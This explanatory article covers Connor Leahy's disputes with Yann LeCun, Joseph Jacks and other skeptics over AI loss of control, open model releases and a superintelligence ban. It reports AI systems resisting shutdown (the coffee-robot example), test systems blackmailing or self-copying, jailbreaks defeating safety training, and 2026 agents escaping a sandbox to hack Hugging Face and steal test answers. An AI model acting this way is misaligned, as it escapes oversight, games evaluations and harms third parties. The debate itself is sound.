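# Connor Leahy's disputes with Yann LeCun and other AI risk skeptics

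## Connor Leahy, his opponents and the question between them

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He argues that such systems pose an existential risk because they could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Since 2023 he has argued this with people who reject it, on the social network X, on conference panels and in long recorded debates. His best-known opponents are the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the investor Joseph Jacks, the programmer George Hotz and the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts under the name Beff Jezos. They disagree with him about how dangerous AI is, who should hold it and what governments should do.

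### From open models to a ban

Leahy came to the subject through large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text and that now power chatbots and most AI agents. In the Modern CTO podcast interview *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he recalled his shock in 2019 at GPT-2, an early LLM from the company OpenAI. Earlier systems had made sense to him because a program that played Go had learned by playing Go. OpenAI had fed GPT-2 text of every kind, and with more data and computing power such models learned to write sentences, then paragraphs, then stories. Leahy grants that LLMs are in some sense "fancy autocomplete", as critics say, but he argues that a system that can write a poem about why someone loves a dog has had to learn a good deal about dogs, poems and love without being explicitly taught. OpenAI at first held back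 the full GPT-2, and Leahy, still a student, built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model.

In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The group set out to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, and give the result away. That December it published the Pile, a large training dataset, and then a series of open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and change. The best known were GPT-J in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX in February 2022, which Conjecture's *Our Story* describes as the largest open-source LLM releases at the time. Leahy has since turned against releasing powerful models openly.

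Leahy next founded Conjecture, a London company, with Black and Gabriel Alfour in March 2022. It worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. At its launch, Conjecture said its backers included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire.

Leahy began campaigning publicly in 2023. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction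 to extinction risk written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed the statement. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, did not sign, so anyone who hopes to settle the matter by authority has to choose which of the three prizewinners to trust.

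Leahy spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, that November. When he testified to Canadian members of parliament in December 2025, he was still running Conjecture and was also advising the nonprofit ControlAI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. The two organizations were already close, since Alfour had helped to found both. ControlAI lobbies for a ban on superintelligence and, by its own count in *Superintelligent AI*, has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and won the support of over 125 in the United Kingdom and over 30 in Canada. According to its staff profile *Connor Leahy*, he has personally briefed the governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

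### What Leahy argues

Shortly before the 2023 summit, Leahy warned that if people build systems better than themselves at manipulation, business, politics and science, and do not control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us". He made nearly the same argument to Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026, saying that a non-human force able to outcompete people in those fields "will, all things equal, be the force deciding the future" (*Evidence*, 2026).

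His reasoning starts from how little anyone understands about AI systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas AI developers grow a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the system performs well. Nobody can yet explain in any detail what those numbers do. Leahy often cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside these networks, and adds that he finds the figure somewhat high. He argues that engineers who do not understand a system cannot show in advance that it is safe. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor until its designer has convinced a regulator that it will not melt down.

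Leahy claims less about AI's motives than his critics often suppose. When Senator Donna Dasko asked him what an AI system would want power for, he answered that we do not know. He pointed to tests in which systems had tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers or blackmail people who threatened to delete them. Such tests establish that this behavior can arise without anyone programming it, but they are little guide to how common it would be in ordinary use. His main argument was about competition. Because software is easy to copy, he expects millions or billions of AI systems with different tasks to compete for resources and influence. He expects forces to emerge from this competition whose goals may be simple or hard for people to grasp. Humanity could lose out without any machine having set out to harm it. This matters to his dispute with LeCun, who holds that intelligence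 does not bring a wish to dominate.

Leahy also thinks time is short. He told the senators that experts widely expect superintelligence within two to five years and rarely put it more than ten years away. He cited no survey for this in his opening statement. He relies on this claim to argue for acting now, but not to argue that the danger is real.

The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on how the term is defined. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), Leahy defined it as AI "more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks" and also "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control". The second condition rules out a safely controlled superintelligence by definition, so the disagreement becomes whether AI that surpasses people must also be able to escape human control. Other definitions leave this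 open. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, require only that the AI substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

Leahy prefers a third wording for legislation. ControlAI took it from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which called for testing and study and contained no ban. He paraphrased the wording to Modern CTO as covering autonomous software that could possibly threaten the existence of the United States government. He concedes that this is very broad, but argues that a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should stop or crawl. That is a fair argument for caution, but such a broad definition is less helpful in criminal law, because a company training a new model would need to know beforehand whether the result will fall under it, and by Leahy's own account nobody can tell. His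 proposal partly addresses this by adding rules for what he calls precursors. The main one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input, and inspectors could look for that while it was happening.

The rest of the program follows the model of arms control. Attempting to build superintelligence would be a crime even if the attempt failed, just as it is with a nuclear bomb. States would sign a treaty and check one another's compliance. Leahy does not want to stop AI in general. He complains that companies blur the difference between superintelligence and other AI, so that anyone who objects to superintelligence has to explain that they have nothing against AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps medical research. He would be open to lifting the ban if generations of scientists worked out how to control something smarter than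 people.

### The opponents

Yann LeCun is one of the founders of modern deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks. He spent more than a decade at Meta, mostly as its chief AI scientist, and now works at AMI Labs, a company he co-founded. He thinks that fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded and that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. He prefers that term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

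Joseph Jacks defends the free release of powerful AI models. He also has a business interest in open-source software as the founder of OSS Capital, a venture firm that invests in companies built on it.

George Hotz became famous in 2007 as the teenager who unlocked the iPhone. He later founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, and tiny corp, which develops software and computers for running AI outside the large companies' data centers.

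Beff Jezos is the online persona of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the AI hardware company Extropic. Under the pseudonym, he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, including AI, to be developed as fast as possible. *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023.

Leahy and his opponents all have a professional stake in the outcome of their disputes. This explains some of the suspicion in their exchanges, but it doesn't affect whether anyone's argument is sound.

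### Three separate questions

The disputes combine several questions that are easier to judge separately: whether advanced AI would escape human control, whether powerful models should be open, and whether the state should restrain development. An answer to one does not determine the others. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still want strict rules against AI-assisted fraud, and fear of powerful models can lead people to conclude that everyone should have a copy.

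The disagreement about control is mostly about engineering. Leahy says that no method exists for controlling a system smarter than its makers and that the present way of building AI is unlikely to yield one in time. LeCun expects engineers to design the safeguards as they design the systems. The dispute also involves values. Some enthusiasts describe humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. A person who welcomes that prospect could accept Leahy's entire forecast and draw the opposite conclusion. Leahy told Modern CTO that he had been in more than one fight over the idea. He calls it sociopathic because, in his view, it means that everyone's children die for the sake of machines. He considers the question of which successors people could endorse one of the hardest in philosophy, and he doesn't claim to have an answer.

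Supporters of open models argue that public weights let outsiders study and improve AI and keep a few companies from monopolizing it. Critics answer that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can remove its safety features. Leahy's proposed ban would apply to superintelligence whether it was built in a corporate laboratory or in the open, so the dispute over open models is chiefly about the increasingly capable models that come before superintelligence.

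Opponents of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to shut out competitors, and they suspect that talk of extinction serves this purpose. Leahy makes nearly the opposite accusation. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that AI companies are hurrying to outrun legislation, and that selling a sandwich to the public involves more regulation than trying to build superintelligence. The two accusations could both be true, since a large company may welcome light rules that burden its smaller rivals but fight heavy ones that would stop its own research.

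At the same hearing, Senator Duncan Wilson suggested that it was already too late to contain the technology, and that pressure on companies in one country would only push the work into another. Leahy replied that allied states should first set up a system of mutual verification and then try to bring in hostile states. He said countries should reserve a right of self-defense against those that refused, as they do with weapons of mass destruction. This gives his opponents grounds for criticism, because a ban that ultimately relies on force carries its own dangers. Senator Paula Simons asked him no questions and said she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

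A 2026 dispute shows how Leahy's instincts differ from his opponents'. Leahy told Modern CTO that the White House had taken Anthropic's model Fable offline because users could trick it into doing things it was supposed to refuse. Technologists protested in an open letter that this was unfair, since every model has the same weakness and nobody knows how to remove it. Leahy thought the weakness they described was an excellent reason to take Fable off the market, rather than a reason to leave it there.

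### The surviving record

The evidence for who said what is uneven. Leahy's long debates survive as recordings, so anyone can hear a remark in context, along with the reply and any later retreat from it. His parliamentary testimony survives in official transcripts, which clerks edit before publication. Only some of the posts on X survive, often only as quoted by other people, who tend to keep the sharpest line and leave out what came before it. This affects the dispute with LeCun most, because much of it took place on X and in short turns on panels, whereas Hotz and Verdon each argued with Leahy at length.

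## Leahy and Yann LeCun on whether advanced AI could escape human control

Leahy and LeCun shared a panel in Davos on January 17, 2024, at an event held to coincide with the World Economic Forum. The organizer, Imagination in Action, lists two other speakers: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also warns about loss of control, and Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, moderated. The event page links to a video of the panel but has no transcript.

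Their exchanges on X are harder to document. Leahy posts as @NPCollapse and LeCun as @ylecun, but no dated post has been found in which either man answers the other. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has undated files of LeCun's posts, evidently from late 2023. In them he answers Tegmark by name and never mentions Leahy, though the files often omit whom he was answering. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* covers LeCun's 2023 arguments with Tegmark and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on extinction risk, rather than with Leahy.

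Comparing the two men therefore means relying on what each told other people. Leahy gave some of his fullest answers in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg for the podcast Clearer Thinking. Greenberg put common objections to him, several of which LeCun also makes.

### The robot and the off button

LeCun argues that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. In a post on Hugging Face, he wrote that if raw intelligence were enough to make people want power and get it, Einstein, Feynman, Euler and Gödel would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither. He expects AI to eventually surpass people but stay under their control.

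Leahy argues that a machine could resist being switched off without being conscious or wanting anything, even to survive. He asked Clearer Thinking's listeners to imagine a robot with human-level intelligence whose owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot smashes through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the coffee machine. When the owner, who intended none of this, reaches for the off button, the robot stops him because it compares the two outcomes and finds that there will be coffee only if he doesn't press it.

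The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a machine cannot pursue a goal while it is off. Energy, knowledge and other resources are also useful for nearly any goal. Leahy concludes that a very intelligent system would by default disempower anyone who stood in its way, without hating them. LeCun's scientists are a poor counterexample because they lived among people about as clever as themselves and shared ordinary human scruples. Leahy instead compares humans, who went to the moon and control the planet, with chimpanzees, who do neither.

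The robot in Leahy's coffee example has one goal and gives no weight to walls, cats or its owner's wishes. A competent engineer would try to make it take all of these into account. Greenberg asked whether an intelligent robot wouldn't know that nobody wanted a rampage. Leahy answered that the hard part is making a system care about what people want, even when it understands them. He said ChatGPT could describe its makers' intentions quite well, then disregard them as soon as a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat its safety training. The coffee example shows that a machine could resist shutdown without malice. How likely that is depends on whether engineers can reliably make machines accept correction, and LeCun is confident that they can.

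### Designing safety in advance

LeCun has said that alignment will be manageable and easier than many people claim, but that the whole discussion is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. In a post on Hugging Face, he compared the work to aviation, writing that the people who made turbojets safe were optimists who believed in solutions, and that nobody could have made a jet engine reliable before jet engines existed. He wrote in another post there that alignment will likewise be "an iterative process of refinement".

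Leahy's own example partly supports this. By 2023 he was calling the coffee robot his "old school" answer, because the AI systems that had been built raised different problems from the ones earlier theorists had imagined.

But refinement requires understanding, and Leahy says developers do not understand their own systems. He told Clearer Thinking that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and that Twitter users defeated their efforts in two hours. He did not blame negligence, and he thought the scientific problem could be solved, perhaps in ten years if the greatest physicists left string theory to work on neural networks. In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he compares AI development to "poking something in a Petri dish".

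LeCun uses nearly the opposite image, describing AI systems in a post on Hugging Face as "white boxes that we design", and argues that this makes them far easier to align than people or animals. He has also mocked the "weird doomer argument" that society should not deploy a technology because the speaker doesn't understand it and believes nobody else does either. Each man is partly right. Engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But they cannot yet tell from those numbers how the system will behave in a new situation, which safety engineers need to know.

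The turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers survive their failures and have time to study them. LeCun expects both conditions to hold. He wrote that superhuman AI "will not be an event" and would begin with systems that learn how the world works, as baby animals do. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes him as calling a "hard takeoff", in which AI far surpasses human abilities in a very short time, "utterly impossible". The commenter also thought extreme versions very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10 percent.

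Leahy thinks humans could lose control quickly, if AI systems rapidly improve their own software and overwhelm humanity, or more slowly, if they take over the economy by replacing human labor. The slower course would give engineers more time, although Leahy doubts that they would notice what was going wrong. LeCun's plan to refine AI as it develops is sensible only if clear warnings come before irreversible damage.

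### Would anyone switch it off?

*Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes LeCun as saying "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" in a public debate with Yoshua Bengio. According to a post on Hugging Face, he expects customers and regulators to put "huge pressures" on companies to get rid of unaligned systems.

Leahy's newer answer to "just turn it off" is that people won't. He told Clearer Thinking that companies' share prices depended on deploying powerful AI widely, that they were building it into infrastructure used by millions of people, and that hobbyists were running open models on their own computers. No single off button could stop all of these systems. Greenberg added that even if 90 percent of companies installed one, the remaining 10 percent could still cause the disaster.

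Leahy's favorite illustration was AutoGPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into an agent that could take actions by itself. Skeptics had earlier told him that nobody would be silly enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet. AutoGPT did so immediately, and when he started an early version, its example goal was to make as much money as possible. Years before ChatGPT, a visitor to his group's online chat had already connected an open model to his computer's command line and watched with amusement as it tried to install software. Leahy had also met people on Twitter who wanted to use such agents to kill as many people as possible. He did not think they could build AGI, but he thought a plan was unsafe if it depended on such people not existing.

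LeCun replies to the problem of malicious users that AI which helps "the bad guys" can also help others defend themselves. This is plausible for fraud and hacking, where defenders can use the same tools. Defensive AI would help less against loss of control, because the defenders' own systems would first have to be trustworthy.

The record on deployment so far is mixed. Companies connected their models to the internet, as Leahy said they would. But Leahy also describes the White House withdrawing Fable, which is the kind of pressure LeCun predicted.

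### Objective-driven AI

LeCun proposes a particular design, objective-driven AI, partly because he distrusts LLMs, and he does not claim that every kind of AI would be easy to control. An LLM produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas LeCun's system would plan before it acted. It would use a world model, an internal simulation of its surroundings, to predict the results of each possible series of actions, then score those results and carry out the best plan.

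In simplified form, the system chooses the actions *a* that make *T(a) + G(a)* as small as possible. *T* measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task, and *G* rises steeply when the plan would break a guardrail, such as a rule against injuring people. Because the guardrails are part of the calculation behind every action, a user could not bypass them with a clever prompt. That would remove the weakness Leahy complained of in ChatGPT.

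An objective-driven design would not remove the problem of the coffee robot, which is itself objective-driven. The robot has a goal, predicts what will happen and picks the plan that yields coffee, but its designers left the off button out of *G*. If they added a rule against blocking the button, the robot could still lock the kitchen door behind it or persuade its owner that all is well. Each evasion would need its own rule or a more general one. To follow a general rule against harm or deception, the robot would have to recognize both in situations that nobody listed, so its designers would probably have to train a neural network to do it. They would then need to understand that network. An error in the world model would also defeat the guardrails, since the machine applies them to what it predicts rather than to what happens.

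These objections follow from Leahy's example, but he is not known to have made them to LeCun. He does not oppose safety by design, and Conjecture was itself trying to make AI systems "boundable and corrigible", meaning that people could limit what they do and correct them. LeCun's design may well turn out safer than an LLM, but nobody has built a human-level version, so "safe by construction" describes what LeCun hopes to achieve.

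### What language models can and cannot do

LeCun has doubted LLMs for years. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported his prediction that they were a passing fad. Later that year, LeCun wrote in a post on Hugging Face that they had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not fix this. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that LLMs had succeeded "because language is easy" and that systems that could pass the bar exam and write code still didn't "deal with the real world".

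One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a child and an LLM receive, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks its arithmetic. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 84 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes through sight. An LLM's training text comes to roughly 10¹³ tokens, each a few bytes long. The child has therefore received dozens of times as much data, most of it about the physical world. The optic nerve figure is the weak point, because another estimate cited there is about a tenth as large, which removes most of the difference. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive. Still, LeCun's broader point that text leaves out a great deal of what a child learns by looking does not depend on the exact ratio.

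Leahy thought in 2023 that LLMs already had the makings of a planner. He told Clearer Thinking, "AutoGPT-type systems are the way I expect the world to end," and explained that AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop. When he asked it for an impressive piece of science, the program prompted the model to list steps toward that goal and then to begin the first. The model requested a web search, AutoGPT ran it and returned the results, and the model selected a link to read. It picked cancer research, saved a note about a promising class of compounds in the program's memory and then looked for papers. Leahy approved each command himself, but the program also had a mode that skipped approval. He considered these agents too incoherent to be dangerous yet and expected engineering to fix that.

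Events have supported Leahy's view on planning. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. On tasks that are largely software work, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A system that succeeds half the time is not reliable, but it could not complete an hour's programming at all without breaking the work into steps and recovering from mistakes. The OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July 2026 needed the same abilities. LeCun can fairly reply that developers also trained models to reason at length before answering, the step he had accused LLMs of skipping, rather than only making them bigger.

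LeCun's doubts about AI's abilities in the physical world are harder to dismiss, because success at writing software is no evidence that a machine can handle objects or find its way around a kitchen.

But that kind of weakness would matter more if an AI system needed a body to escape control. Leahy's scenarios take place mostly on computers. He imagines a thousand copies of a brilliant and pitiless mind that are told to maximize money and do so by hacking the stock market, stealing bitcoin and blackmailing competitors.

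LeCun's position also has a gap. In the same 2023 posts, he wrote that systems built on the LLM blueprint would remain "difficult to control" and "dumb". His confidence about safety applies to objective-driven AI, which is a different design. If LLM agents become as capable as people before objective-driven AI arrives, his own account gives little reason to think they will be safe.

### The agents that left their sandbox

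In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the hosting company Hugging Face. Leahy and LeCun have both commented on the attack, which makes it the closest thing to a shared test of their views.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been confined to sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week.

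Leahy had discussed the attack in an August interview, which Ashby (2026) summarizes in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. By Leahy's account, OpenAI had set an agent a test, and when the agent struggled, it apparently worked out that stealing the answers from Hugging Face would be easier. It broke out of its sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Leahy drew a far larger lesson from this than LeCun did, arguing that superintelligence would be "an adversary" rather than a weapon or a tool.

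LeCun's explanation is closer to Leahy's theory than it sounds. An agent that attacks a company to finish a test resembles the robot that smashes a wall to fetch coffee, and neither needs a wish to dominate. "Exactly what they've been asked to do" is true only of the goal, since nobody had asked for a break-in. The attack also took place during testing, so a promise not to deploy dangerous systems would not have prevented it.

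LeCun has a good case on the remedy, since better isolation would probably have stopped these agents. The labs' carelessness is a reason to improve their practices before concluding that containment is hopeless. But if Leahy's account is right, the agents found flaws that the designers did not know existed, and more capable agents will find more. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or worked around restrictions. These incidents fall far short of the disempowerment of humanity, but they weaken LeCun's claim in a 2023 Hugging Face post that there wasn't "a shred of evidence" of AI posing a fundamentally new kind of safety problem.

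### Ridicule and alarm

LeCun has usually treated talk of extinction as foolish and harmful. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). In his posts he called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of companies that sell closed models, a charge tied to his support for open ones. By 2026 he was calling Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" in remarks to Forlini, and saying that warnings from AI executives had left the public "scared shitless". Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026) reports a similar objection to predictions of mass unemployment, which LeCun said were making high school students depressed. He does not name Leahy in any of these remarks. They also concern the effects of the warnings, which don't show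 whether the warnings are correct.

Leahy speaks as though an AI emergency has begun. He told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that the world was in "the last calm before the storm". He later wrote *The Compendium* with Gabriel Alfour and three others. It argues at length that the race to AGI leads to catastrophe. When a reader brought up the prologue's hostile tone, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues replied that it was "an explicit choice" and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off.

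Leahy dislikes describing in detail how the catastrophe would happen. He complained to Greenberg of "futurist whack-a-mole", in which a critic finds one flaw in one scenario and dismisses the whole danger. His reluctance is understandable, since any detailed forecast is likely to get some things wrong. But it also makes his position harder to test and easier for LeCun to dismiss as science fiction.

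## Leahy and the supporters of open models

Leahy opposes the open release of the most powerful AI models, but he first became known for helping to release open models. In 2021 and early 2022, EleutherAI published GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which imitated OpenAI's GPT-3. The largest GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters (weights), GPT-J had 6 billion and GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. By EleutherAI's own count, people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times.

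### Why EleutherAI released its models

The project began as a joke. Leahy recalled suggesting on a chat server that it would be fun to copy GPT-3, in an interview recorded about two years later for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. Someone replied, "This, but unironically." Google lent the volunteers specialized chips through a research program, and the cloud company CoreWeave later let them use its hardware in return for help testing it.

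They soon found a more serious purpose. Training a large model is extremely expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs far less. If EleutherAI trained and released one, academics and safety researchers with little money could study it. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives this as the first of three reasons for releasing a model. Researchers need a network's weights to study what happens inside it, and a company that sells access only to its model's answers does not provide them. Some abilities also appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It wanted the research done before more dangerous models arrived.

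The second reason was that secrecy would not work. EleutherAI estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of GPT-3's damage by publishing its paper on the model, which showed that a fairly simple design worked if it was big enough. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1 percent of users would do nearly all the harm, and that the well-funded ones could build their own models. When the Open Source Initiative's interviewer asked Leahy whether he was afraid of the consequences, he said that if a few hackers could build such a model, the Russian government certainly could.

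The third reason concerned disinformation. EleutherAI called language models "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had to learn to cope with them, as it had with doctored photographs. The group said the companies' practice of keeping models on their own servers had many of the marks of "security theatre".

The research argument has held up well, since outside researchers did use the models to study how LLMs work. But leading AI companies also used the Pile, so EleutherAI's openness helped the laboratories it was meant to balance. The argument about secrecy is weaker because its percentages were guesses. It also dealt mainly with governments and rich companies, although a small criminal gang that cannot buy a supercomputer can still download a model.

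### How far Leahy changed his mind

In 2019, before EleutherAI existed, people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2, arguing that it would set a bad precedent. EleutherAI also said early on that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that releasing everything had never been EleutherAI's position. He took the case for openness seriously, saying that people had once feared electricity too, and that requiring a license to have it at home would have been a mistake. He thought the optimists' argument was somewhat stronger for the language models of the time. But he said that nuclear weapons also use electricity and are "a whole different class of thing". He expected that someone would eventually build a truly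 dangerous AI system, and he hoped its makers would be able to keep it to themselves.

Leahy's new company, Conjecture, kept its research private by default. One online post described this as a shift in his beliefs about open source. Leahy replied that EleutherAI, at least while he led it, had released specific models for specific reasons and withheld some discoveries. The post's author then removed the phrase. No similar charge from LeCun or Jacks has been found.

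Leahy's reply is fair about releases, because he stated the limit years before he campaigned for a ban. His views have changed more on two related questions. He told the Open Source Initiative that telling people not to do AI was "hopeless", because it was too profitable and scientists found it too tempting, but he now asks governments to stop part of it. In the same interview he was "very optimistic" that researchers would soon understand neural networks as white boxes, whereas he now bases much of his case on how little they understand. If the research that open models were supposed to make possible will not be finished in time, the best reason for releasing stronger ones is much weaker.

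He has also come to worry about what people could build from a released model. In November 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, he said a dedicated group of hackers with a few graphics cards, some MacBooks and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, might already be able to build AGI if they were very lucky. He compared the model to a lump of uranium, which looks harmless but needs only engineering to become a bomb. He thought a large company was more likely to build AGI first, but said open-source developers were better placed to try strange ideas because they had less to lose. When the host asked which open-source work had surprised him, he refused to say.

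No hobbyist is known to have built AGI this way since. If the claim is true, Leahy's own policy would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can find a data center that uses as much power as a town but can hardly check every laptop. His argument would justify keeping the next powerful model private, but it would also mean that a ban might already be too late.

### The debate with Joseph Jacks

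Leahy and Joseph Jacks debated open models live on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2023. No transcript has been found, so this section cannot reliably summarize their opening claims and replies.

The title of Jacks's interview with Complete Tech Heads, *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES*, quotes him and sums up his general position. In the interview, he discussed his investments in open-source companies, OpenAI and regulatory capture, and whether humanity could lose control of AI. Leahy partly agrees that delaying AI would do harm. He told the Open Source Initiative that a shortage of intelligence might be keeping society from solving most of its problems, and that scientists who worked a hundred times faster would improve the world more than almost anything in history.

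The two men therefore disagree less about what AI could achieve than about which mistake would be worse. A needless delay would do irreversible harm, because people would die whom faster medical research could have saved. But people could lift the restriction later, whereas they could not undo a permanent loss of control. How much this difference matters depends on how likely such a loss is. If the chance is tiny, as Leahy's opponents think, it cannot justify giving up very large benefits for long.

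### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun has made the fullest case for openness, beginning with a political argument. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expected people to get almost all their information through AI assistants, some of them built into smart glasses. He argued that no assistant can be free of bias, because people disagree about what bias is, and that democracies deal with the same problem in newspapers by having many of them.

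Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. LeCun therefore wants some of them to publish their models so that others can fine-tune them, or train them further on new data. He described two projects by groups that could not have paid for a model of their own. One was to make Meta's Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages, and the other was to give people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce, medical information in local languages.

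He also argued that openness speeds up progress. People had downloaded Llama 2 millions of times, he said, and thousands had suggested improvements. Meta could afford to give it away because it earned its money from advertising and business customers, and if an outside developer built something useful on Llama, Meta could buy it.

In June 2026 LeCun made much the same case at the United Nations, but without Meta. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of the speech, in which LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important part in a shared global model and that this "didn't quite fly". He now promotes Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one model together. Each partner would keep its data on its own computers and send the others only the parameters learned from it. The partners could then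 adapt the finished model to their own languages and values.

LeCun predicts that open AI will win as open-source software did on the internet, where cheap computers running free programs replaced expensive proprietary systems in the early 2000s. The comparison is incomplete, because a volunteer could improve free software on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading LLM takes an enormous amount of hardware. LeCun himself said that the models individual countries had produced were good but not great, and that people "will just use the best system that's around". Tapestry would therefore have to come close to the best commercial models to do much for the diversity he wants.

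His argument about concentration does not depend on his view that extinction fears are unfounded. Someone who takes the danger seriously can still object to three or four companies choosing what billions of people read. Leahy himself warned on the podcast Eye on AI in November 2023 about monopolies in AI and the risk of leaving such powerful technology in a few hands.

### Copies that nobody can take back

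A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, close an account, fix a fault or withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Leahy used this reasoning to explain Conjecture's secrecy, saying that a group cannot take back what it releases. He compared holding back a result until someone had checked its safety to wearing a seat belt.

Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. An LLM refuses dangerous requests because its makers trained it to, and further training can undo that. LeCun wants people in India and Senegal to be able to fine-tune models, but a developer cannot easily allow this while preventing users from training away the safeguards. In *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Buteau summarizes Leahy's similar warning that even an AI with built-in limits could become dangerous if people removed the limits or ran it in an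 open-ended loop. Leahy and Beff Jezos also discussed the risk of publishing military technology, such as open-source designs for the F-16 fighter, in their debate on Machine Learning Street Talk, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*.

LeCun agrees that open systems need some limits. He told Fridman that the objective-driven systems he hopes to build could include a minimum set of guardrails that everybody would accept, even if the systems were open. Such guardrails might stop a user who can only type requests, but they would not stop someone who has the whole system on their own computer and can delete them. EleutherAI now researches safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If that work succeeds, it would remove much of this objection, but nobody can yet rely on it for the most capable models.

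LeCun's other answer is that the dangerous uses are harder than they look. He told Fridman that studies increasingly suggested an LLM gave people trying to make biological weapons little more help than a search engine and a library. He also said that a team with exact instructions and 50 experienced engineers would still blow up a dozen rocket engines before one worked. This is a good argument where the difficult part is practical work in a laboratory, but it is weaker for hacking, because the model can write the malicious code itself.

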